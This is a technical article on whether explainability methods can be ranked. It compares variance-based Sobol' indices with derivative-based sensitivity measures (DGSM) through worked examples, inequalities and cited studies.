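# Whether explainability methods can be ranked, and why different methods answer different questions

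## What do explanation methods compute, and what would it mean to rank them?

An explanation method describes how a model's output depends on its inputs. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops these methods for machine learning. It exists because many modern models are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. For example, a bank can see that its model rejected an applicant without knowing whether income or existing debts decided the result.

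Most of these methods treat the model as a function $f$ that takes $d$ inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_d$, called features, and returns a single number. In the bank's model, the features might be income, debts and age, and the number might be the estimated chance of default. In an image classifier, a feature might be a patch of the picture, and the number might be a score for "cat". Many methods also need a probability distribution over the inputs, which describes how often each combination of values occurs, because an average over all applicants depends on who applies.

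A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it mattered. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the features. This is a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs.

Local and global explanations can differ a lot, even for a simple model. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where the two features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, a small change in $x_2$ changes the output but a small change in $x_1$ does not, so a local explanation based on small changes assigns all the importance to $x_2$. At $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, it assigns all the importance to $x_1$. Globally, the features play identical roles, so any sound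 global measure must give them equal values. SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods are mostly used for local explanation. Sobol' indices, which are shares of the output's variance, and DGSM, which is an average of squared slopes, are global.

Scientists and engineers had this problem with their simulations before machine learning did. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, took shape in the 1970s and 1980s as computing power became available. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that machine learning developed largely independently of it, and they list tools that the two fields developed separately. Variance-based sensitivity analysis uses a method of splitting a function into simpler terms that dates back to Hoeffding in 1948. Friedman redeveloped the approach for machine learning in 2001 under the name partial dependence.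 Ablation analysis, in which machine learning researchers change a learning program's settings one after another, closely resembles the older one-factor-at-a-time designs. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still find XAI and surrogate modelling (the building of fast learned substitutes for slow simulations) to be largely separate fields. Anyone who compares methods from only one of these fields is therefore likely to leave out good candidates from the other.

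### Ranking features and ranking methods

"Ranking" can refer to features or to methods. An analyst who runs a feature attribution method on the bank's model gets a ranking of features, with income first, debts second and age third. A researcher who compares methods wants a ranking of the methods themselves, such as SHAP above LIME. When two methods rank the same features differently, people naturally want to use a ranking of the methods to decide which feature ranking to believe.

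Practitioners now mostly choose explanation methods without a ranking. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, at 70.6% of respondents, and they named 16 techniques within it. Asked why they picked a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. Of all respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and people who like these tools were probably more willing to answer.

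The same team used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The lack of formal definitions matters most for ranking, because methods can't be ranked by accuracy unless someone has written down what they are supposed to compute.

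### Target quantity, estimator and score

We can't rank a thermometer against a barometer, because one measures temperature and the other measures air pressure. Two thermometers measure the same thing, so we can rank them by putting both in melting ice. The one that reads closer to 0°C is more accurate, at least at that temperature.

The example has three parts that people tend to confuse when they discuss explanation methods. Temperature is the target quantity. The thermometer is an estimator, a procedure that approximates the target. The distance from zero in the ice bath is the score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call the target quantity the "estimand", a term from statistics, and define it as what would settle the question if someone could compute it exactly. They trace many failures in research on language models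 to confusing two targets. A researcher shows how to predict a concept from a model's internal activity, and then claims that this activity controls the model's behaviour. Control is a separate quantity and needs separate evidence.

For explanations that measure importance, Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, gives a general recipe for a target quantity:

$$I_f(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(s_f(X_j),\, s_f(\tilde X_j)\big) \,\big]$$

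Here $X_j$ is the feature under study, $\tilde X_j$ is a perturbed version of it, $s_f$ is a summary of the model's output, $d$ measures the difference between two summaries, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the input distribution. With the bank's model, an analyst could shuffle incomes among the applicants, record how much each applicant's result changes, and average the changes. The average over the whole distribution is the target quantity, and the average over a few thousand sampled applicants is an estimate of it. Under standard conditions, the estimate approaches the target as the sample grows. The score is the gap between the estimate and the target, which an analyst can measure in a simulation where the true value is known.

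Changing $d$, or adding random noise to the incomes instead of shuffling them, changes the target quantity, which is easy to mistake for improving the estimator. In the product model above, the average squared slope with respect to $x_1$ is exactly 1/3, so an estimator of that quantity that returns 0.34 is better than one that returns 0.40 from the same number of model runs. A third procedure that returns 0 could be a flawless estimator of a different quantity, the share of the output's variance due to $x_1$ alone. That share is 0 for this model because the output averages to zero at every fixed value of $x_1$.

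Ghidini concludes that an estimated explanation is wrong if and only if it fails to converge to the true value or to come close enough to it. This criterion requires a target but gives no way to choose one. Ghidini also allows that a good explanation might be a useful one, though usefulness is harder to score. A practice from sensitivity analysis can help with choosing a target. Scholbeck and colleagues describe how analysts begin with a "setting", which defines what importance means for the task. For example, they may look for the most important features (factor prioritization) or for features unimportant enough to hold constant (factor fixing).

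In machine learning the true value is often unknown, or the target was never stated. Researchers then score explanations by faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model does. There are several competing measures of faithfulness. An explanation scores well on *comprehensiveness* if removing its top features changes the output a lot, and on *sufficiency* if those features alone nearly reproduce the output. *Infidelity* measures the error in the output changes that the attribution numbers predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that for any two of these measures, there are two explanations of the same output that they rank in opposite orders. Four features are enough to produce the conflict. So a researcher comparing a fixed set of explanations can still reverse the result by changing the measure.

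### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

Even if researchers agree on a list of criteria, whether they can rank the methods depends on how the methods perform on those criteria. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each method is better than the other on some criterion, neither dominates, and the two are incomparable. A total order ranks every pair of items, while a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. In both, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

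Incomparable methods differ from tied ones because a small improvement to either method would break a tie but usually leaves incomparable methods incomparable. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) found the same pattern when they compared algorithms for training neural networks in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*. One algorithm can reach a better result than another in a fixed time but take longer to reach a given standard. They left such pairs unranked, arguing that methods that force a total order misrepresent them.

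Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, supply a worked case for explanation methods. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first round of ratings and the three researchers then revised all of them against the literature, so the numbers are expert judgements about the relative standing of these ten methods, and nobody should read them as measurements. Three of the ten are enough to show both dominance and incomparability. (Anchors is a method that explains a prediction with a short if-then rule.)

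| Property | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that matter | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves out no feature that matters | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stable under small changes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 3 |

SHAP dominates LIME because it ties on the number of features and rates higher on every other criterion. SHAP and Anchors are incomparable because Anchors gives much shorter explanations, while SHAP rates higher on at least one other criterion. Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten methods, one method dominates the other in nine, and LIME is the dominated method in six of those. Four methods are dominated by at least one other, and the remaining six by none. The ratings therefore support the claim that some methods are worse than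 others, but they are far from enough to rank all ten from first to tenth.

A researcher can always rank all the methods, apart from ties, by weighting the criteria and adding up the scores. Sovrano and colleagues do this for individual provisions of the EU's AI Act. For Article 86, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation, they give equal weight to three groups of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and SHAP scores 0.80 to Anchors' 0.68. The order held when they varied the weights within each group, but it can change when the groups are weighted differently. If complexity counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the same ratings give Anchors 0.76 and SHAP 0.75. That weighting might well suit someone writing to a rejected loan applicant, but probably not someone preparing a technical file.

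### Two positions

One position is that some methods are simply better than others, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) takes it in its title. The review sorted published studies by, among other things, whether the modellers varied the features together or one at a time from a fixed starting point. Of 78 papers in environmental science, 31 used a global sensitivity analysis and 22 changed one feature at a time, while at least 44 concerned nonlinear models. The product model shows how changing one feature at a time can mislead. If both features start at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and only one moves, the output stays at zero. An analyst would conclude that neither feature matters, which is hard to defend as a different perspective on the model's global behaviour, because together the two features account for everything the model does.

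The other position holds that each method reveals a different aspect of the model. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, count the search for a single best technique among the field's misconceptions. Their example is the counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A rejected applicant who wants a loan next year needs a counterfactual that leaves out age, since nobody can become younger, while one who suspects age discrimination needs a counterfactual that includes it. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the choice depends on which mathematical properties one wants a method to have.

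Sensitivity analysts disagree in much the same way. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, present the methods as addressing one general question, how uncertainty or changes in the inputs relate to uncertainty in the output, with different assumptions and amounts of computation. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) argues that each measure defines an important factor differently, and that analysts often pick the measure they know or the one their field traditionally uses. Both descriptions can be true, because "relate to" can refer to a slope, a share of variance or many other quantities, so methods that address the same general question can still have different target quantities.

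The two camps also disagree less than their slogans imply. Freiesleben and König accept that when two methods estimate the same quantity, as with the two thermometers, speed and accuracy are fair grounds for comparing them. The camps still dispute how many explanation methods estimate the same quantity, and whether any method dominates the rest on criteria that its users would accept.

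## What do variance-based and derivative-based measures each tell us about a model?

It is easiest to check whether two methods estimate the same quantity when both quantities have exact formulas. Sobol' indices and the DGSM (derivative-based global sensitivity measure) have such formulas, and both can be calculated by hand for small models. Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the model's output, which is the output's average squared distance from its mean.

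### The variance decomposition

The variance-based approach begins by splitting the function into pieces. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for computing the indices, write the split as

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1,2,\dots,d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. Each single-feature piece, $f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_i] - f_0$, is how far the average of the output $Y$ moves from $f_0$ when $x_i$ is fixed and the other features vary. The piece $f_{ij}$ is the interaction of two features, which is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$. Later pieces are the interactions of three or more features.

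Take $f = x_1 + 4(x_2 - \tfrac12)(x_3 - \tfrac12)$, where the three features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The mean output is 1/2. When $x_1$ is fixed, the product term still averages to zero, so the average output is $x_1$ and $f_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12$. For any fixed value of $x_2$, the product term also averages to zero because $x_3 - \tfrac12$ does, so the average output stays at 1/2 and $f_2 = 0$. By symmetry $f_3 = 0$, so the whole product term is the interaction $f_{23}$.

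Every piece after the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features. With independent features, it follows that the product of two different pieces also averages to zero, so their variances simply add up:

$$V(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1,2,\dots,d}$$

In the example, $x_1$ alone contributes 1/12, which is the variance of a uniform feature on (0, 1). The interaction contributes $16 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac19$, and the total is 7/36.

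### Learning a feature and fixing a feature

The first-order Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that comes from one feature's own piece:

$$S_i = \frac{V(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{V(Y)}$$

A scatterplot shows what the numerator means. Puy and colleagues ran the model $y = 3x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 - 2x_3$ at 1,024 sampled points and used the same runs for all three features. They plotted the output against each feature in turn, cut each plot into 30 vertical slices and averaged the output within each slice. The more those averages vary, the larger the feature's first-order index. For this model the exact values are about 0.76 for $x_1$, 0.18 for $x_3$ and 0.05 for $x_2$.

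The index is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of $x_i$. That makes it the right measure for an analyst who can determine only one uncertain feature and wants to choose the one that would reduce the variance most. The sensitivity analysts Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola call this setting factor prioritization. Reducing the variance is only useful, though, if it could change a decision.

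In the three-feature example, the first-order indices are 0.43, 0 and 0. The zeros are averages, so learning the value of a feature with a zero index can still change the output's variance. Learning that $x_2 = \tfrac12$ lowers the variance from 0.19 to 0.08, because the product term vanishes, while learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises it to 0.42. Averaged over all values of $x_2$, these changes cancel exactly.

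An analyst who wants to simplify the model has a different problem, factor fixing. A first-order index of zero is no guarantee that a feature can safely stay at one value, as $x_2$ shows. The analyst needs the total index,

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{V(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $x_i$. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, once every other feature is known, and it equals the sum of the shares of all pieces that contain $x_i$. With three features, $T_1 = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. Homma and Saltelli proposed it in 1996 to avoid computing the full decomposition, which has $2^d - 1$ terms. For ten features that is 1,023 terms, against 20 first-order and total indices.

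If $T_i = 0$, then $x_i$ has no effect at all. A variance can't be negative, so the average in the numerator is zero only if the remaining variance is zero essentially everywhere. For larger values, the index gives the cost of fixing. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, use the formula

$$T_i\,V(Y) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]$$

where $x'$ is the same point as $x$ except for a fresh random draw of $x_i$. So fixing $x_i$ at a randomly chosen value causes an average squared error of twice $T_i V(Y)$. For $x_2$ in the example that is 2/9, which is more than the output's entire variance. Fixing $x_2$ at its midpoint halves the error.

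The total indices in the example are 0.43, 0.57 and 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both $x_2$ and $x_3$. $x_1$ ranks first by the first-order index and last by the total index. Both indices are exact, so a better estimator could not remove the disagreement. An analyst with money to measure only one feature should choose $x_1$, and an analyst who had to fix one feature would also change the output least by fixing $x_1$.

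Reversals like this also happen in less tidy models. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) reports first-order and total indices for the six-feature Hartmann function, a standard test function. The feature $x_2$ has the lowest first-order index of the six, 0.007, and the second-highest total index, 0.40. The first-order indices add up to only 0.34, so interactions account for about two thirds of the variance. In a model without interactions, each feature's two indices are equal.

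### Average slopes

The derivative-based approach grew out of a screening method that Max Morris published in 1991, which needs few model runs. The analyst scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, divides each range into a few levels and runs the model at a random point on this grid. The analyst then moves one feature by a fixed step $\Delta$, runs the model again and divides the change in output by $\Delta$ to get an elementary effect. Doing this for all $d$ features from $R$ starting points takes $R(d+1)$ runs. A high mean effect indicates a strong overall influence, and a high standard deviation indicates a curved effect or an interaction.

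In the three-feature example, every elementary effect of $x_1$ is 1. The effect of $x_2$ is $4(x_3 - \tfrac12)$, which ranges from −2 to 2 and averages zero because positive and negative values cancel. To prevent this, Campolongo and colleagues proposed in 2007 to average the absolute values instead.

Kucherenko and Iooss object that Morris's method can miss rapid changes because its steps are large. Suppose a model computes $\sin(6\pi x)$ and the grid has four levels, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The output is zero at all four, so every elementary effect is zero, even though the output completes three full cycles between −1 and 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

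The DGSM avoids this by shrinking the step to nothing and sampling from the whole input distribution:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate it, Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability*, draw $N$ random points, compute the partial derivative at each and average the squares. For the sine model the exact value is about 178. The DGSM suits an analyst who wants to know how steeply the output changes, on average, when one feature moves a little and the others stay where they are. Here are all the measures so far for the three-feature example:

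| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Mean absolute slope | DGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.33 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.33 |

The four columns contain three different orders. Even the two slope measures order the features differently, because squaring gives extra weight to the places where the output is steepest. Kucherenko and Iooss call the mean absolute slope and the DGSM equivalent in practice, because the same runs yield both and each limits the size of the other. That is reasonable for spotting features with almost no effect, but the two measures can still order features differently.

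### When slopes and variances give the same shares

For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, again with uniform features on (0, 1), the slopes are 3 and 1 everywhere. The DGSM values are 9 and 1, so $x_1$ has a share of 0.9 and $x_2$ a share of 0.1. The variances that the features contribute are 9/12 and 1/12, which gives the same shares. There are no interactions, so it makes no difference which Sobol' index the analyst uses. (The mean absolute slopes would give 0.75 and 0.25.)

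The agreement has a general reason. Suppose the model is linear in $x_i$, so that $f = a(z)\,x_i + b(z)$, where $z$ stands for the other features. The slope is $a(z)$, and the DGSM is the average of $a(z)^2$. Once $z$ is known, the only variance left comes from $x_i$, and it equals $a(z)^2/12$. Averaging over $z$ and dividing by the output's variance gives

$$T_i = \frac{\nu_i}{12\,V(Y)}$$

Duan and Ökten credit this 2011 result to Sobol'. The 12 comes from the variance of a uniform feature on (0, 1), which is 1/12. For another distribution with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the same argument gives $T_i = \sigma_i^2 \nu_i / V(Y)$.

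A model can be linear in each feature without being a straight-line model, since the slope for one feature may depend on the others. The three-feature example is such a model. For $x_2$, the formula gives $\tfrac43 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \div \tfrac{7}{36} = \tfrac47$, which is the total index in the table. The formula generally does not give the first-order index. Kucherenko and Iooss write that the first-order and total indices coincide for any function linear in $x_i$, but that holds only if the slope $a$ is constant. For $x_2$, the first-order index is 0 and the total index is 0.57.

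The formulas also show how the DGSM and the total index are related. Both average the squared change in output when one feature moves and the rest stay fixed. For the total index, the feature jumps to a fresh random value. For the DGSM, it moves by a tiny step, and the analyst divides the change by the size of the step. If the output is a straight-line function of the feature, the slope is the same for any step size, so one measure determines the other. Otherwise, the DGSM multiplied by a constant that depends on the feature's distribution gives only an upper limit on the total index.

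### Requirements and losses

Sobol' indices need only an output with finite variance, so they work for models with jumps, such as decision trees or an accept-or-reject rule. The DGSM needs slopes, because it averages their squares. If a model returns 1 when $x \ge \tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise, an analyst who approximates the slope with steps of 0.00001 will find a slope of zero at nearly every point, and a slope of 100,000 at about one point in 100,000. The expected average of the squares is 100,000. A step ten times smaller would make it ten times larger, so the estimate grows without limit as the step shrinks.

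A bigger practical problem is that the DGSM depends on the units of each feature. If $x_2$ in the model $3x_1 + x_2$ is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres reduces its slope from 1 to 0.01 and its DGSM from 1 to 0.0001. The Sobol' indices stay at 0.9 and 0.1 because the outputs don't change. Comparing the raw DGSM of income in dollars with that of age in years is therefore meaningless. This can be fixed by scaling all features to a common range or by multiplying each DGSM by the variance of its feature, but the measure then depends on the feature's spread as well as the slope.

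Neither approach gives the direction of an effect, because both use squared quantities. The models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ have the same Sobol' indices and the same DGSM. A rejected loan applicant couldn't use either measure to find out whether more savings would help or hurt. Kucherenko and Iooss also define an average of the slopes that keeps the sign, but positive and negative slopes can cancel, as they do for $x_2$ in the three-feature example.

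A DGSM also mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions. A value of 1.33 could come from a constant slope of 1.15 or, as in the example, from a slope that depends entirely on another feature. Comparing the first-order and total indices distinguishes these cases. To do the same with derivatives, the analyst has to average the squared second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, a measure that Kucherenko and Iooss trace to Friedman and Popescu. In the example, this average is 16 for the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ and zero for the other two pairs, which correctly identifies the only interaction.

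The variance-based approach depends more on independence, because without it the variances of the pieces no longer add up. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Each feature has a first-order index of 0.9 and a total index of 0.1, so the total is smaller than the first-order part it should include. Learning $x_1$ removes 90% of the variance because it also reveals most of $x_2$, but if $x_2$ is already known, $x_1$ accounts for only the last 10%. The indices are therefore no longer shares that add up to 1. Correlated features are normal in machine learning, and in the bank's model, income and debts are almost certainly correlated. The DGSM is 1 for both features whatever the correlation, but its exact relationship to the total index no longer holds.

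### Heavy-tailed outputs and entropy

All Sobol' indices rely on variance being a good summary of uncertainty. When the output has a heavy tail, so that extreme values are fairly common, a few of those values can dominate the variance, and for some distributions the variance is infinite. Yang (2023), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, discusses a known example, the ratio $y = x_1/x_2$, where the features follow chi-squared distributions with 10 and about 14 degrees of freedom and the output has a long right tail. The total indices of the two features are nearly equal, at about 0.55 each, but $x_1$ is more important by measures that compare the whole distribution of the output before and after fixing a feature.

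Entropy is one such measure. For an output with probability density $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y) = -\int p(y) \ln p(y)\, dy$$

and it is larger when the probability is more spread out. Yang uses an entropy version of the total index, in which the entropy that remains once all the other features are known replaces the variance that remains. It puts $x_1$ first in the ratio example. There is a first-order version as well, based on mutual information, which is the average drop in entropy from learning one feature. In the three-feature example, the mutual information between $x_2$ and the output isn't zero, although the first-order Sobol' index is, because learning $x_2$ changes the spread of the output without moving its mean.

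Entropy is awkward as an index because it can be negative. For example, a uniform distribution of width 1/2 has an entropy of $\ln \tfrac12$, or about −0.69. Yang instead uses $e^{H}$, which equals the width of a uniform distribution and is a kind of effective width for other distributions. Dividing the effective width when all other features are known by the effective width when none are known gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

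Entropy and variance can rank features differently even when no tail is heavy. The Ishigami function, another standard test case, is $y = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4 \sin x_1$, with all three features uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The total Sobol' index ranks $x_1$ first, at 0.56 against 0.44 for $x_2$. Entropy ranks $x_2$ first. When the other features are known, $x_2$ leaves the output with an effective width of more than 5, against about 3.4 for $x_1$. Yang attributes the difference to the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, which gives $x_1$ much of its variance and is very strong near the ends of the range. The squaring in the variance magnifies the large values that result, and the logarithm in the entropy shrinks them.

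The main obstacle to using entropy is cost. On three simple two-feature functions, Yang needed 100 million samples to get all the errors below 1%. Slopes offer a cheaper substitute, through the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid X_{\sim i})] \le H(X_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right]$$

With 100 samples, the estimate of the last term was within 1% of its true value. The inequality holds even when the features are dependent, and it becomes an equality if they are independent and the output always rises, or always falls, with $x_i$. Yang also tested it on 1,000 randomly generated functions of three features, and the right-hand side ranked the features in the same order as the entropy index in about three quarters of cases. That makes it useful for a first screening, but it shouldn't be used to rank features of similar importance.

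Heavy-tailed features, rather than heavy-tailed outputs, are a problem for the DGSM. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that for some common heavy-tailed distributions, the usual upper limit on the total index doesn't exist. It proposes weighting the squared slopes differently across the feature's range.

### Number of model runs

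Practitioners usually choose the DGSM because it takes little computation. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) still gives this reason, along with the heavy computation needed to estimate total indices. How much computation an analyst saves depends on how they obtain the derivatives.

If the analyst approximates the slopes by small steps, both measures take $N(d+1)$ runs: one at each of $N$ random points, and one more for each feature at each point. The DGSM therefore takes fewer runs only if it needs a smaller $N$. According to Yang, $N$ for total indices is usually in the thousands or tens of thousands. Kucherenko and Iooss say that the DGSM generally needs fewer points, but their evidence is limited. On a test function with four features, the upper limits they computed from the DGSM lay above the true total indices once $N$ reached about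 30, but limits that were far too high would also lie above them. Kucherenko and Song measured the errors directly for three features of an eight-feature function. As $N$ grew, the error in the total index shrank slightly faster than the error in the DGSM-based limit.

Reverse-mode differentiation greatly reduces the computation needed, because it works backwards through the model's calculations and gives the slopes for all the features at once. Kucherenko and Iooss say it takes no more computation than four to six ordinary runs per point, however many features there are. With 1,000 features and 1,000 points, that means the equivalent of at most 6,000 runs, compared with about a million for the total indices. Neural networks are trained with the same technique, under the name backpropagation, so their slopes are readily available. Many scientific simulators have no code for reverse-mode differentiation,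 so computing the DGSM for them still takes many runs when there are many features.

Some analysts avoid choosing between the two measures by fitting a simpler function to the model and computing both from it. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) uses a sum of standard curves, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The variance in the numerator of the total index for $x_i$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms that involve $x_i$. The DGSM for $x_i$ is a sum of the same squares, with larger weights on the terms that oscillate faster in $x_i$.

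## When do variance and derivatives disagree about which input matters most?

A feature that accounts for much of the output's variance can't have a very small DGSM, because the output can't vary with a feature without being steep in it somewhere. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, turned this into an inequality for independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1:

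$$T_i \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\, V(Y)}$$

Here $T_i$ is the total index, $\nu_i$ is the DGSM and $V(Y)$ is the variance of the output. No such inequality holds in the other direction, so a feature can have a very large DGSM and account for almost none of the variance. The two measures can therefore rank the same features differently.

### Ruling features out

To see why the inequality holds, let $u$ be the sum of all the pieces of the variance decomposition that contain $x_i$. The average of $u^2$ is $T_i V(Y)$, and $u$ has the same slope with respect to $x_i$ as the model, because the other pieces don't involve $x_i$. With the other features fixed, $u$ is a curve that averages to zero over the range of $x_i$, so it is a sum of cosines $a_k \cos(k\pi x_i)$ with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The average square of the $k$-th cosine is $a_k^2/2$, and its average squared slope is $k^2\pi^2$ times as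 large. These averages add across the cosines, and $k$ is at least 1, so the curve's average squared slope is at least $\pi^2$ times its average square. Averaging over the other features gives the inequality.

The two sides are equal for a single half-wave. For a straight line the bound is 22% too high, and for a curve with many half-waves it can be hundreds of times too high.

Sobol’ and Kucherenko recommend derivative-based measures for screening, or finding features that an analyst can safely ignore. If the cutoff is a total index of 0.01, the analyst can drop every feature whose DGSM is less than about a tenth of the output's variance. The inequality also implies that fixing $x_i$ at a random value causes an average squared error of at most about $0.2\,\nu_i$. When an analyst drops many features at once, their small effects can add up. Kucherenko gives a condition for this case in *The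 history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*. If the DGSMs of the dropped features sum to at most $0.01\,\pi^2 V(Y)$, the remaining features account for at least 99% of the variance.

A loose bound can still be good enough for screening. Kucherenko and Song computed bounds for a standard test function with eight features, and each bound was 4.9 times the feature's total index. The bound for the most important feature was 3.83, which is useless because an index can't exceed 1. The bound for each of the four least important features was 0.0005, so an analyst could drop all four without estimating a total index.

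For features that aren't uniform between 0 and 1, a different constant replaces $1/\pi^2$. The constant is the variance for a normally distributed feature and four times the variance for an exponentially distributed one. When Sobol’ and Kucherenko tried the normal-distribution version on a smooth function of 15 features, the bounds were 1.00 to 1.26 times the true total indices.

The guarantee concerns an average over all inputs, so a feature with a tiny average effect can still matter a lot in a few cases. Suppose the output is $x_1$, plus $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is above 0.99. The total index of $x_2$ is 0.009 and its bound is 0.011, so most analysts would drop it. But in 1% of cases, $x_2$ can move the output as much as $x_1$ does over its whole range. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) warns about this risk when analysts use global rankings to remove features, and compares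 global with local rankings to find where it happens.

### Why the bounds don't give a ranking

A feature with a bound of 0.9 could have a smaller total index than a feature with a bound of 0.3, since either index could be close to zero. In Kucherenko and Song's figures for the six-feature Hartmann function, $x_1$ has the highest DGSM-based bound but only the fourth-highest total index, while $x_6$ has the highest total index but only the fourth-highest bound. $x_3$ ranks last on both measures.

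A ranking needs lower bounds as well. Kucherenko and Song derive some, which require extra model runs at the ends of each feature's range. They also derive a second upper bound that is usually tighter than the first. In the eight-feature function, the total index of $x_1$ is at least 0.166 and that of $x_3$ is at most 0.137, so $x_1$ must rank higher. The index of $x_2$ could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.97, so it could rank above or below $x_1$. Kucherenko and Song conclude that the bounds rank all the features of this function correctly, but the bounds guarantee only a partial order. They come out in the right order here only because the output has the same shape of curve in every feature.

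Palar and colleagues write that the DGSM is a scalable alternative to a full Sobol' analysis because it gives upper bounds on total indices. These bounds justify using it to discard features, but not to rank those that remain.

### Three models with different orders

Sobol’ and Kucherenko built a counterexample to ranking by the DGSM:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right)^5$$

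Each term of the sum has a variance of 1/12. The product averages to zero over either of its features, so it is a pure interaction. Its variance is $2500 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{11{,}264} \approx 0.0185$, which brings the output's variance to about 0.352. The interaction counts fully towards both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so each has a total index of 0.289, compared with 0.237 for $x_3$ and $x_4$.

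The output is linear in $x_1$, with a slope between −0.6 and 2.6. In $x_2$ it is a fifth power, nearly flat in the middle and steep at the ends. When $x_1 = 1$, for example, the slope in $x_2$ is 1 at $x_2 = \tfrac12$ and 8.8 at either end. Squaring and averaging the slopes gives DGSMs of 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1.

Sobol’ and Kucherenko warn that ranking by these values may lead to "false conclusions", because $x_2$ seems more important than the other three features together. For some purposes, it is. Suppose all four features are measured with small independent errors of the same typical size. The average squared error that each feature causes in the output is proportional to its DGSM, so $x_2$ contributes 3.26 units and the other three together contribute 3.22. An engineer who can install only one better instrument would reduce the output error most by using it on $x_2$.

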